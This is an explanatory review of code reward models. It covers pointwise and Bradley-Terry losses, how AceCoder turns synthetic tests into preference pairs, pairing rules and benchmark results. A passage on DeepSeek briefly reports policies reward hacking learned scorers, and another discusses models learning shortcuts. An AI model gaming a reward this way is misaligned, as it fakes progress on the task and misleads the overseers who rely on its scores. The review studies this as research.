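# Code reward models trained on preference pairs from test execution and synthetic feedback

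## Reward models for code and the losses that train them

A reward model for code is a neural network that takes a programming problem and a candidate program and returns a score, which should be higher the better the program solves the problem. In best-of-N sampling, developers draw N programs from a language model and keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they use the scores as rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to write high-scoring programs more often. The language model that writes the programs is called the *policy*, an older term for a rule for choosing actions. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) treats each token the model writes (a word, a fragment of one, or a symbol) as an action.

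Much of what such a scorer learns comes from tests. A *unit test* is an input together with the output that a correct program returns for it. *Fault-Aware Neural Code Rankers* (Inala, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a typical problem from APPS, a collection of 10,000 exercises from coding websites. The task is to write a function that returns the first perfect square greater than a given integer, and there are four tests: 6 should give 9, 36 should give 49, 0 should give 1, and −5 should give 0. Suppose the policy writes a function that takes the square root, rounds down, adds one and squares the result. It passes the first three tests and crashes on −5, so its *pass rate*, the share of a problem's tests that a program passes, is 0.75. A function that rounds the square root up and squares it passes only the first test, because it returns 36 for 36 and 0 for 0 and also crashes on −5.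 Its pass rate is 0.25.

### Why score a program that could be run

A learned scorer is most useful when there are no tests, which is often the case. Inala and colleagues had in mind a programmer who accepts suggestions in an editor. To check suggestions by running them, that programmer would have to write tests for every request and install every dependency, and the surrounding code may be too unfinished to run. A generated program might also delete files, so running it safely requires an isolated environment. A trained ranker needs tests and execution only while its developers build the training set.

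Execution also takes time, though how much depends on the setup. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared their reward model with CURE, a method in which a language model writes tests for each problem and the program that passes the most tests is chosen. On 467 contest problems, with eight programs and eight tests each, CURE took 3.20 seconds per problem in addition to the time spent writing the programs, while the reward model took 0.31. But about two thirds of CURE's time went into writing the tests, so a project that already has tests would save much less. Compiling also takes time, and *RM -RF* (2026) proposes a learned scorer for generated unit tests partly to avoid compiling and running them each time. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) reports a smaller saving from replacing test execution with static checks, which inspect source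 code without running it. For one code model, this cut the time per training sample from 29.3 to 26.5 seconds, or roughly a tenth, so speed alone is a weak reason to train a scorer in a setup like that.

The quality of the tests matters more. The perfect-square problem's text contains one worked example, in which 6 gives 9, and both of the wrong functions above pass it. Le and colleagues note that the hidden tests for contest problems are often more comprehensive than the example tests, with corner cases that break programs that looked correct. Good hidden tests come mostly from programming contests, so they are expensive and few. Developers can have a language model generate problems and tests in bulk, but then there is no known-correct solution to check the corner cases against. The CodeScaler team trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy by reinforcement learning on 24,000 contest problems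 and, separately, on nearly twice as many synthetic problems. The contest problems gave the better policy, with an average benchmark score of 14.41 against 11.51. The two sets differ in their problems as well as their tests, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of test quality alone.

Some tests are wrong. In *ACECODER*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found "severe hallucinations" in the tests a language model wrote for them, and *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) treats errors in synthetic tests as inevitable. A scorer trained on test results inherits these errors through its labels.

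### What the model takes in, and what the loss compares

The phrase "pairwise reward model" can mean two different things, and papers do not always make clear which.

One meaning concerns the input. A *scalar reward model* takes a problem and one program and returns a number. A *pairwise comparator* takes a problem and two programs and returns a judgment of which is better, without scoring either. To rank eight programs, a scalar model runs eight times, while a comparator that judges every pairing runs 28 times. The comparator's judgments may not form a ranking, because it can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. Scalar scores cannot produce such cycles. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loss of expressive power, since scores for n objects have n − 1 free parameters and a full table of pairwise probabilities has n(n − 1)/2.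 For eight programs, that is 7 against 28. The loss may matter little for code if the labels come from pass rates, because preferences based on a single number per program cannot form a cycle.

The other meaning concerns training. *Pointwise training* fits each program's score to that program's label, such as pass or fail. *Pairwise training* fits the difference between the scores of two programs for the same problem. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), which studies models that score single steps of reasoning, reduces the contrast to whether a step is correct versus whether step A is better than step B.

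Developers can train a scalar model with either a pointwise or a pairwise loss. *MARTI-MARS²* (2026), for example, trains the same existing 8-billion-parameter reward model both ways to compare the results. The finished models have the same form and take the same input. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) stress that pairing in such cases is a choice of algorithm rather than a property of the feedback, because developers often have a separate rating for every answer and construct the pairs themselves. The choice does affect the available training data. If three of eight programs pass their tests and five fail, pointwise training has eight labelled examples and pairwise training has fifteen pairs. If all eight pass, pointwise training still has eight examples, but pairwise training has no pairs.

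### Pointwise losses

Write s for the score a model gives a program, and y for the label, 1 if the program passed all its tests and 0 if not. The sigmoid function σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. Two losses are common:

cross-entropy = −[ y · log σ(s) + (1 − y) · log(1 − σ(s)) ]

squared error = (σ(s) − y)²

If a reward model scores a correct program 2.0 and a wrong one 0.5, the sigmoid converts these scores to pass probabilities of 0.88 and 0.62. With natural logarithms, the cross-entropy is 0.13 for the correct program and 0.97 for the wrong one. The squared errors are 0.01 and 0.39. Most of each loss comes from the wrong program, because its predicted probability of passing is above 0.5.

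Squared error and cross-entropy both also give the lowest expected loss when the predicted probability equals the actual pass rate. If 70 per cent of the programs that the model cannot tell apart pass, the expected loss is lowest at σ(s) = 0.7. For confident mistakes, squared error can never exceed 1 for a single program, while cross-entropy keeps growing as the score moves further in the wrong direction.

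Cross-entropy also works with more than two outcomes. The model then assigns a probability to each possible result of a test run, such as a crash or a wrong output, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the result that occurred.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

The standard pairwise loss comes from a statistical model of contests, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. Each contestant has a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength. If the score is the logarithm of the strength, that chance depends only on the difference between the scores:

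P(A beats B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B)) = σ(s_A − s_B)

For code, the contestants are two programs for one problem. A *preference pair* consists of the two programs and a label saying which is preferred. With s₊ for the score of the preferred program and s₋ for the other, the *Bradley-Terry loss* is

loss = −log σ(s₊ − s₋)

so training amounts, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, to logistic regression on reward differences.

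With the earlier scores of 2.0 for the preferred program and 0.5 for the other, the difference is 1.5, so the preference probability is σ(1.5) = 0.82 and the loss is −log 0.82 = 0.20. Equal scores would give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. The slopes of the loss with respect to the two scores are always equal and opposite, here −0.18 for the preferred program and +0.18 for the other, so minimizing the loss widens the gap between the scores without pushing their average up or down.

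Adding 10 to both scores leaves the difference at 1.5 (12.0 − 10.5), so the probability and the pairwise loss stay the same, but the pointwise losses change.

| Loss, summed over the two programs | Scores 2.0 and 0.5 | Scores 12.0 and 10.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.10 | 10.50 |
| Squared error on the sigmoid | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Adding a constant to the scores of all programs for a problem doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss, and the constant can be different for every problem, so a Bradley-Terry score is not a probability of correctness. CodeScaler, which is trained with this loss, gives correct programs an average score of 10.94 and wrong ones 3.77. The gap is wide and useful, but reading the sigmoid of 3.77 as a probability would imply that a typical wrong program is 98 per cent likely to be correct.

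The constant doesn't affect the choice among programs for one problem, because it shifts all their scores equally. Lee and colleagues point out that it also doesn't change the best policy in the usual form of reinforcement learning, which penalises the policy for drifting from its starting point. But it distorts comparisons of scores across problems, for instance when someone keeps the best tenth of a large pool of programs as training data, or sets one threshold below which a program counts as wrong.

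In practice the constant carries some information. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this on six reward models for general assistant answers. From each score they subtracted the mean score of other sampled answers to the same prompt, which preserves every ranking within a prompt but removes most of the scores' information about differences between prompts. They then kept the top 30 per cent of the whole pool. Compared with selection on raw scores, this lowered the human helpfulness ratings of the kept answers for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Three of the six were trained with a pairwise loss, so their raw scores carried some information across prompts even though that loss did not require it. They could probably have carried more, since in a separate experiment with 1.7-billion-parameter models, a pointwise loss on the ratings led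 to selections 0.18 points better than the Bradley-Terry loss did. The answers were not programs, and how far the result applies to code is an open question.

Lee and colleagues analyse an alternative to the Bradley-Terry loss, a pairwise loss that fits the difference in scores to the difference in ratings by squared error. For the two perfect-square functions, with pass rates of 0.75 and 0.25, the target difference would be 0.5. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only which program did better. Adding the same constant to both scores changes neither loss.

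### From critics to reward models

The first learned scorers for code used pointwise labels. Researchers had already trained models to rank answers to mathematics problems, and in June 2022 Inala and colleagues at Microsoft applied the idea to general Python programs. They sampled 100 programs per APPS problem from each of four language models, ran them all, and trained CodeBERT, a network with 125 million parameters, to predict the results. There were between 5 and 40 wrong programs for each correct one. The researchers' main idea was to have the ranker predict how a program fails as well as whether it fails, using labels such as "wrong output" and "crash" or finer ones for the type of error. Training minimised cross-entropy, and a program's score was the predicted probability of the label "correct". Rankers with only two labels did significantly worse, especially on programs from the smaller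 language models. When the best ranker chose one program out of 100, the share of problems that OpenAI's Codex solved rose from 26 to 39.6 per cent on the validation set and from 3.8 to 4.5 per cent on the harder test set. Codex could solve every validation problem at least once in 100 attempts.

CodeRL, from Salesforce Research, followed a month later and used a learned model in a different role. Le and colleagues ran each program the policy wrote and assigned it a return: −1.0 if it did not compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it failed any test and +1.0 if it passed all of them. A single number for a whole program is a crude signal, since one stray space can break the program, so they trained a second network, the *critic*, to predict which of the four outcomes a program would have. They trained it with cross-entropy again, and used its probabilities at each token to decide how strongly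 that token should count in the policy's update. The reward still came from the tests. A version of the critic acted as a ranker only during the generation of new programs, when it picked the most promising failures for a repair model to fix.

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Coder-V2*, used a learned reward model for reinforcement learning even though they had test cases for every coding prompt. They could have used the test results directly, with a reward of 1 if a program passed everything and 0 otherwise, but some prompts had few tests with incomplete coverage, which made that signal noisy. They trained the reward model on the data from the compiler and tests, and they describe it as more robust than the raw signal and better at generalising. Their evidence is a chart for two in-house sets of LeetCode problems, on which the reward model "clearly outperforms" the raw signal.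 They give no numbers in the text, and they mention preference data without naming the loss.

The reward model learned from the same tests whose results the team distrusted, so it is unclear why it should be more reliable than those tests. One plausible explanation is that a network fitted to many thousands of programs cannot easily reproduce the quirks of each problem's test suite, and averages them out. This works only for random errors. If the tests for a whole class of problems omit the same corner case, the model will learn the omission.

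DeepSeek soon moved away from the approach. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using feedback from test cases for LeetCode problems and says that rule-based checks resist manipulation. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company used no neural reward models for reasoning tasks, including coding, when training R1-Zero. It had seen such models lead to *reward hacking* in large-scale reinforcement learning, where the policy raises its reward without solving the task any better. This differs from the 2024 worry about noisy test suites, which give wrong rewards even when the policy isn't exploiting them. A learned scorer can look accurate on ordinary programs and still fail on the ones a policy writes after thousands of updates against it. Zeng and colleagues returned to learned rewards, also in 2025, using the Bradley-Terry loss and preference pairs built from pass rates.

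## Turning test results into preference pairs

AceCoder, the pipeline that Zeng and colleagues built, turns ordinary Python code into about 300,000 preference pairs without a person writing tests or comparing programs. It began with 124,006 entries from three public collections, two of programming instructions with answers and one of standalone Python functions. Many of the questions were too messy to test, so the first step was to rewrite them.

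### Writing the tests and filtering them

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, read each entry and wrote a new question in the style of LeetCode, a website for practising coding interviews. The prompt specified a question that a single function can answer without files or databases, and about 20 tests with constants for every input and expected output. The model returned 18.26 tests per question on average. It saw a reference program in its prompt but predicted the expected outputs from the text alone, without any code being run, and Zeng and colleagues call the tests "imagined".

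In a hypothetical problem, a program must return the second-largest distinct number in a list, or None if there isn't one. GPT-4o-mini writes 17 tests for it, and 16 are correct. One correct test has an expected output of 7 for the list 4, 9, 7. The incorrect test has an expected output of 8 for the list 8, 8, 3, where the right answer is 3.

To remove such errors, the team had a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct from Alibaba, write one solution to each question. They ran this proxy solution on the tests and deleted every test it failed. They then dropped any question with fewer than five tests left, because it might be too ambiguous. In the example, a correct solution returns 3 for 8, 8, 3, so filtering removes the wrong test and keeps the other sixteen, which are correct. The filtered dataset has 87,149 questions, 70 per cent of the original number, and 1.38 million tests.

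The surviving questions have 15.87 tests on average, so they lost only two or three each if they started with about as many as the others. The dropped questions ended with four or fewer. The proxy solution therefore seems to have agreed with either nearly all of a question's tests or very few. This split seems more likely to come from unclear questions that the two models interpreted differently, or from solutions that crashed on every input, since isolated errors in the expected outputs would not produce it.

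The filter depends on a single program that nobody checks. Suppose the proxy solution in the example sorts the list and takes the second-to-last element without removing repeats. It returns 8 for 8, 8, 3, so the filter keeps the wrong test. It also fails seven correct tests, five where the largest number is repeated and two where there is no second value, so the filter deletes them. The ten remaining tests are consistent with each other, which Zeng and colleagues believe is why filtering helps. But here the tests together describe the wrong function, and every label for the question is based on it.

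He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, measured how well such tests separate right programs from wrong ones. They followed AceCoder's recipe on 165 problems from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the test writer and 50 programs per problem. The filtered tests failed only 2.59 per cent of the correct programs but passed 32.49 per cent of the wrong ones. These *false passes*, wrong programs that the tests label correct, were a much bigger problem on this set than wrong expected outputs.

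Two features of the recipe could explain this. Language models that write test inputs directly tend to write small ones, on which even a very slow program finishes in time. The filter also deletes any hard test that the proxy solution fails, even if the test is correct.

He and colleagues then tried a different method, in which a model wrote a slow brute-force solution, which is easier to get right than a fast one, and they ran it on edge cases to get the expected outputs. They also added one input of the maximum size to catch slow programs. With these tests, the share of wrong programs that passed fell to 17.67 per cent. Contest problems depend more on efficient algorithms than AceCoder's questions do, so the 32 per cent figure may be too high for AceCoder's dataset.

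### The pair rule

With the tests in place, the team sampled 16 programs per question from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the model they would later turn into the reward model, and ran all 1.39 million of them. Write s₊ for the pass rate of the preferred program and s₋ for that of the rejected one. Two programs form a pair if

s₊ > 0.8, s₊ − s₋ > 0.4, and s₋ > 0

The first condition stops a half-working program from being preferred just because the alternative is worse. On a question with 16 tests, the preferred program has to pass at least 13. On a question with five, it has to pass all of them, since four out of five is exactly 0.8 and the pass rate must be above that.

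The second condition exists because a small difference in pass rate may not mean that one program is more accurate. The third excludes programs that pass no tests. Zeng and colleagues found that many of these had small syntax errors or needed a Python package that was missing during evaluation, so a pass rate of zero was often a poor measure of the program's method.

Here are five invented programs for the second-largest question, scored on the sixteen right tests.

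| Program | Behaviour | Tests passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | 16 | 1.00 |
| B | Crashes if there is no second value | 14 | 0.88 |
| C | Does not remove repeats | 9 | 0.56 |
| D | Returns the second-smallest number, which is right for lists of three different numbers | 6 | 0.38 |
| E | Correct method, but lacks an import | 0 | 0.00 |

Five programs make ten possible pairs, and three of them survive.

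| Pair | Gap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.13 | Dropped, gap too small |
| A over C | 0.44 | Kept |
| A over D | 0.63 | Kept |
| B over C | 0.31 | Dropped, gap too small |
| B over D | 0.50 | Kept |
| C over D | 0.19 | Dropped, C passes too few tests and the gap is too small |
| Any program over E (four pairs) | 0.38 to 1.00 | Dropped, E passes nothing |

The rule drops the pair A over B, which compares a correct program with one that misses a corner case. When the preferred program passes every test, the rejected one always fails more than 40 per cent of them, so the reward model trains on fairly obvious failures. In best-of-N sampling from a good policy, many wrong candidates will look more like B than D.

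In return, the wide gap protects the order of a pair against errors in individual tests. With 16 tests, a gap above 0.4 means the preferred program passes at least seven more tests than the other. Correcting one wrong test can shrink that lead by at most two, if the preferred program now fails it and the rejected program now passes. At least four tests would have to be wrong in this way for the rejected program to come out ahead. With five tests, two wrong tests would be enough to reverse the order.

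The rule discards much of the data. The pairs came from 46,618 of the 87,149 questions, or 53 per cent. (Zeng and colleagues put the share at 37.34 per cent, which is close to the result of dividing 46,618 by the original 124,006 entries.) No pair met the conditions on the other 40,531 questions, so about 650,000 programs that the team had already sampled and run had no effect on the reward model. Pointwise training could have used all of them. Some of those questions were presumably so easy that all 16 programs passed, or so hard that none passed any tests. But a question on which eight programs score 1.0 and eight score 0.7 also gives no pairs, even though it has plenty of right and wrong programs to compare.

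The questions that contributed gave 6.6 pairs each on average. Sixteen programs can make up to 64 qualifying pairs, if eight are good and eight are bad enough, so a typical question had either only a few good programs or only a few bad enough ones. The training set therefore leans towards questions that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct sometimes solves and sometimes gets badly wrong.

### Other rules for pairing

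The main alternative is to prefer programs that pass every test over programs that fail at least one. *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment* (2026) defends this rule on the grounds that a program that fails an edge case is still incorrect, however many other tests it passes. Its method trains a model to rank a group of candidates, rewards it for placing correct programs above incorrect ones, and does not compare programs with the same result. For the five programs above, this rule keeps four pairs, with A preferred over each of the others. It recovers the difficult comparison between A and B but loses the preference for B over D. It also brings back E, whose only fault is a missing import.

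Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2024), in *PLUM*, used the strict rule but removed programs that did not run, which would exclude E. They had tried using such programs as rejected examples and found no consistent improvement. They trained the policy directly on the pairs, without a reward model, using methods such as direct preference optimization, which makes the policy more likely to write the preferred program and less likely to write the rejected one. GPT-4 wrote the tests together with a reference solution, and the team kept the tests only if that solution passed them. Between 42 and 64 per cent of the solutions passed, depending on the source of the questions. This filter is weaker than AceCoder's in one respect, because the same model writes both the tests and the solution, so a misreading of the question is likely to affect both.

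Zhu and colleagues trained two versions of the CodeScaler reward model to compare rules for building pairs. The strict rule paired programs that passed every test with programs that failed at least one, while the looser rule counted any pass rate above 0.7 as good. In best-of-8 sampling, the strict version averaged 42.88 and the looser one 42.41. When the models provided rewards for reinforcement learning, the strict version led by an average of 0.62 points, but the looser one did better on two of the four benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to hidden errors in programs that pass most of their tests. The differences are small, though, and the looser rule was not AceCoder's, which has a higher threshold and a minimum gap between the two pass rates.

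The comparison also used contest problems with verified tests, where a program that fails one test is almost certainly wrong. With synthetic tests, the test itself may be wrong. In the earlier example, the faulty proxy solution left nine correct tests and one wrong one. Program C, which makes the same mistake as the proxy, passes all ten. The correct program A passes nine, as does B, and D passes seven. The strict rule ranks C above A, producing a *reversed pair*, in which the worse program is labeled as the better one. Under AceCoder's rule, the question yields no pairs because the largest gap in pass rate, 0.3, is too small. A strict rule therefore probably suits verified tests better than synthetic ones, but the CodeScaler experiment does not test this.

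Some teams take at most one pair from each problem. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) describes pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring programs among those that compiled, which gave 3,868 pairs from 5,000 APPS problems. This makes the score gap as wide as the available programs allow, but it can still be narrow if they all score about the same.

*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) tests individual functions as well as whole programs to choose each pair. From eight samples per problem, it takes one program that solves the whole task and one that doesn't. Among the passing programs, it gives priority to those whose functions all pass their own tests. Among the failing programs, it gives priority to those in which some functions pass and others fail, because the mixed results show which part is responsible for the failure. AceCoder's minimum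 gap tends to exclude such partly working programs from the rejected side.

All of these rules need tests, which usually come from contest sites or a strong model. In *DSTC* (2024), the policy writes both the programs and the tests. The paper's selection method widened the difference in quality between chosen and rejected programs, but in 36.9 per cent of the pairs, both programs still passed or both failed. To get a reliable order anyway, the method attaches a test to each program and applies the preference to the program and test together.

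### How well the trained model selects programs

To turn Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct into a reward model, Zeng and colleagues added a layer that converts its internal state at the last token into a single score. They trained the whole network for one pass over the pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, which took 24 hours on eight A100 GPUs. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter version.

They tested both by best-of-N sampling with three policies. The table gives averages of nine scores from four benchmark families: HumanEval, MBPP, BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench. In greedy decoding, the policy writes one program by taking the most probable token at every step. The mean is the average score of 64 random samples, which is the expected score from picking one of them at random. The oracle score is the share of problems for which at least one of the 64 programs is correct, so no method of selecting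 among them could score higher.

| Policy | Greedy | Mean of 64 | 7B reward model, best of 64 | 32B reward model, best of 64 | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 24.8 | 22.4 | 38.6 | 41.7 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 40.9 | 36.4 | 49.3 | 49.8 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 51.0 | 57.8 | 59.2 | 78.9 |

In their abstract, Zeng and colleagues report average gains of 10 points for Llama and 5 for Qwen with 32 samples. Their detailed results for 32 samples show smaller gains over greedy decoding, with 8.0 points for Llama and 2.6 for Qwen using the smaller reward model, and 8.7 and 4.4 using the larger one.

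The 7B reward model closes only 27 per cent of the gap between greedy decoding and the oracle for Llama, and 11 per cent for Qwen. Increasing the number of samples from 16 to 64 programs raises the average by only 1.6 points for Llama and 0.2 for Qwen, and Llama's score on MBPP falls from 76.5 to 74.6. A larger set of candidates is more likely to include a correct program, but also more likely to include a wrong one that the reward model scores too highly.

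The large gains for Mistral and Llama should be interpreted with care because the reward model is built on a model that codes better than the policy. Sampling 64 programs from Llama and ranking them with a reward model built on Qwen scores 49.3, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct scores 55.2 with a single greedy attempt. Ranking Qwen's own programs is a harder test because the reward model and the policy start from the same network. The smaller reward model adds 2.6 points there, mostly from LiveCodeBench, MBPP and BigCodeBench, while HumanEval falls from 91.5 to 90.9.

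Zeng and colleagues also trained one version of the reward model without the test filter and another on a different *backbone*, the existing language model they build the reward model from. The scores below are averages for best-of-16 sampling.

| Selection method | Llama's programs | Qwen's programs |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, no reward model | 40.9 | 55.2 |
| Llama backbone, filtered tests | 41.6 | 54.0 |
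| Qwen backbone, unfiltered tests | 45.2 | 56.6 |
| Qwen backbone, filtered tests | 47.7 | 57.6 |

Filtering adds 2.5 points on average for Llama's programs and 1.0 for Qwen's. Llama's scores improve on every benchmark. Qwen's score falls from 91.5 to 90.2 on HumanEval, and from 86.0 to 82.9 on HumanEval Plus, which checks the same problems with more tests. HumanEval has 164 problems, so these drops amount to two and five problems, and chance could account for them. Chance could also account for Qwen's average gain. Even so, a filter with a single proxy solution seems to do more good than harm.

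Changing the backbone from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct matters more, adding 6.1 points for Llama's programs and 3.6 for Qwen's. (Zeng and colleagues report the second gain as 2.4, but their averages of 54.0 and 57.6 give 3.6.) With the Llama backbone, selecting among 16 of Qwen's programs is worse than taking Qwen's single greedy answer. They suggest this is because Qwen's coder models saw far more code in pretraining.

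The choice of base model affects how much credit the pairs deserve. Zeng and colleagues compared their Qwen-based model with three general-purpose reward models on Llama's programs, again with 16 samples. The general models scored 37.3, 41.1 and 42.5, against 47.7 for AceCoder's. They concluded that earlier reward models lacked reliable training signals for code. But the general model that scored 41.1 was built on Llama-3.1-8B, and AceCoder's pairs on a Llama backbone reach only 41.6. With roughly the same base model, AceCoder's pairs beat general preference data by only half a point. The pairs may mainly help a model apply knowledge of code it already has.

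The backbone experiment can't settle this, because the pairs may have changed along with the backbone. Zeng and colleagues say they always sample the training programs from the reward model's own backbone. If they did so here, the Llama version was trained on Llama's programs, which contained different mistakes, and the pair rule kept different questions.

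## Preference pairs made without running tests

AceCoder labels its preference pairs by running tests, which is hard for code that depends on outside packages or on the rest of a project. Three methods from 2024 instead use an assumption to decide which program in a pair is better. CodeFavor assumes that an edited program is better than the version before the edit. CodePMP assumes that a larger model writes better programs than a smaller one. CodeUltraFeedback assumes that a language model can rate programs against written criteria.

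Each of these assumptions fails for some pairs. The preferred programs may also share a visible trait unrelated to quality, such as one model's style or more comments. A reward model can then fit its training labels by detecting that trait, a failure known as learning a *shortcut*. It will misjudge good programs that lack the trait and bad programs that have it.

### Edits by programmers and by models

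In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained pairwise comparators on edits. Some of the edits came from commits, which are saved changes in a project's history, each with a short message and the code before and after the change. In the *Commit-Instruct* procedure, Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct reads a commit, explains the change, and answers whether it clearly improves the code. If the answer is no, the commit is discarded. If the answer is yes, the model writes an instruction that both versions could be answering, a criterion on which the later version is better, and a reworked copy of each version that brings out the difference. The reworked later version becomes the preferred program.

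In one example, a programmer replaced strings such as "application/pdf" in a lookup table with named constants from a shared class. Llama wrote an instruction for a function that finds the right converter for a file format, and a criterion for maintainable code with the formats defined in one place. Of 22,469 Python commits, 91.9 per cent became pairs. The rejections were not always sensible. Llama discarded one commit as minor, although it stopped a package from crashing on import when an optional component was missing.

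The other procedure, *Critic-Evol*, needs no human code. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 50,661 programming instructions, and the 70-billion-parameter model reviewed each answer. In 17.9 per cent of cases, the larger model found little to improve and produced no pair. In the rest, it named a criterion and wrote a revised program, which became the preferred answer in the pair. For example, one draft counted the words in a text with a loop. The larger model rated the draft correct but rewrote it with Counter, a class in Python's standard library, to make it more concise and efficient.

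Together the two procedures produced 62,236 pairs: 20,641 from commits and 41,595 from revisions. Neither procedure involved running code, so a revision that introduced a bug would produce a pair with the preference reversed.

The comparator reads four labelled fields in a fixed order: the instruction, program A, program B and the criterion. Liu and colleagues trained it in two versions. The classification version produces a single token and prefers A if P("A") > P("B") for that token. The generation version writes a short comparison and a verdict, and a set of rules extracts the verdict. The comparison makes the reasons for the verdict visible, but this version takes many more tokens. By default, the team trained one model on each of the two sets of pairs and averaged the models' weights.

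Leaving the criterion field empty lowered the accuracy of a classifier built on Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, from 95.2 to 82.6 per cent on security but raised it from 63.0 to 64.8 per cent on correctness.

These figures come from CodePrefBench, a benchmark of 1,364 pairs that the team assembled. Test runs determine the right answer for the 660 correctness pairs, processor instruction counts for the 352 efficiency pairs, and a static analyser for the 207 security pairs. For the other 145, the right answer is the program that developers preferred. Eighteen developers also judged the correctness, efficiency and security pairs, with three judging each pair. The table gives accuracy in per cent and uses the classification version of each trained model.

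| Judge | Correctness | Efficiency | Security | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers, majority vote | 84.9 | 74.9 | 59.7 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 68.9 | 78.3 | 99.0 | 82.2 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which made the pairs | 55.7 | 76.0 | 96.6 | 76.1 |
| Mistral Nemo before training | 51.4 | 69.7 | 82.9 | 68.0 |
| Mistral Nemo, commit pairs | 54.5 | 79.3 | 96.1 | 76.6 |
| Mistral Nemo, revision pairs | 59.8 | 70.5 | 95.7 | 75.3 |
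| Mistral Nemo, averaged weights | 58.0 | 76.1 | 96.6 | 76.9 |

The trained Mistral Nemo has a higher average than the developers, but only because of security, where the developers rated 73.9 per cent of the pairs as equally secure and got half credit for each. The developers lead by 27 points on correctness, though they make mistakes there too. In one task that involved counting certain lower-case letters, all three developers missed the word "lower-case" and the models did not.

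Three developers spent a combined 23.4 minutes on each pair, and Liu and colleagues put the cost at $6.10, based on California's minimum wage. The classifier costs about 120,000 times less. The real gap is probably wider, since programmers usually earn more than the minimum wage. But the classifier can't replace the developers for judging correctness, because its 58 per cent accuracy is close to the 50 per cent that guessing would give.

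Part of the weakness on correctness probably comes from the labels. Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote and filtered all the pairs, yet when comparing two programs it picks the correct one only 55.7 per cent of the time. But revising a program is a different task from comparing two, and Mistral Nemo outperformed Llama-3-70B-Instruct after training on the revision pairs. Training on revision pairs also gave better results on correctness than training on commit pairs for all four base models in the study. There were twice as many revision pairs, however, so the difference can't be attributed to the kind of edit alone.

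A comparator trained on these pairs could learn what a revised program looks like. In all three worked examples in the paper, the preferred program opens with an import line that the rejected one lacks. Three examples are too few to establish how common this is among the 62,236 pairs, but a model could learn this kind of cue without learning what either program does.

To prevent other shortcuts, Liu and colleagues included every pair in both orders, so that position doesn't reveal which code is preferred. They also removed the comments from the revision pairs, because comments written by a language model may make faulty code "sound right". When they left the comments in for both training and evaluation, Mistral Nemo's accuracy on correctness fell from 63.0 to 52.1. A smaller Mistral model gained a point on correctness but lost 12.6 points on security. Average accuracy fell for both models.

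Another experiment helps test whether the reward model relies on the stronger model's style, although the team ran it to study whether a reviewer is too lenient with its own drafts. The 70-billion-parameter model wrote both the draft and the revision in each pair. Accuracy on correctness was 60.7, compared with 59.8 when the smaller model wrote the drafts, so it doesn't seem to depend on recognising the larger model. Accuracy on security fell from 95.7 to 89.4. The preferred program was still always the revised one, so the experiment doesn't test whether the reward model favours signs of revision.

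CodePrefBench scores can't rule out a preference for repaired code either. In the benchmark's security pairs, the secure program is always a repair by OpenAI's GPT-4o, so a model with that preference would score well. In its correctness pairs, the right program is a person's reference solution and the wrong one comes from a language model, so the preference might not help. That would fit the trained models' high scores on security and low scores on correctness. However, Mistral Nemo already scored 82.9 on security before any training, so those pairs may be easy.

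In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) built a later dataset of more than 350,000 pairs, partly from commits, and used stricter filters. They kept only single-file changes that a project had accepted and not reverted, and whose purpose several models agreed on. They also made pairs by inserting bugs into existing answers. In these pairs the edited program is the rejected one, which should weaken the link between revision and preference.

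### A larger model's program over a smaller model's

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *CodePMP*, assigned labels without examining the programs. They collected source code from GitHub and had a language model describe what each piece of code does. Two DeepSeek coding models, one with 6.7 billion parameters and one with 1.3 billion, then each wrote a program for every description. They always labeled the larger model's program as preferred. The dataset covers 28 million files and 19 billion tokens. The procedure implies one pair per file, which would give about 28 million pairs, more than 90 times as many as AceCoder has.

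Yu and colleagues use these labels for an intermediate stage of training. They train an existing language model, Qwen2, on the code pairs, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of pairs from the task they care about. The loss in the code stage is the sum of the Bradley-Terry loss on each pair and an ordinary language-modelling loss, which trains the network to predict each token of the preferred program from the tokens before it.

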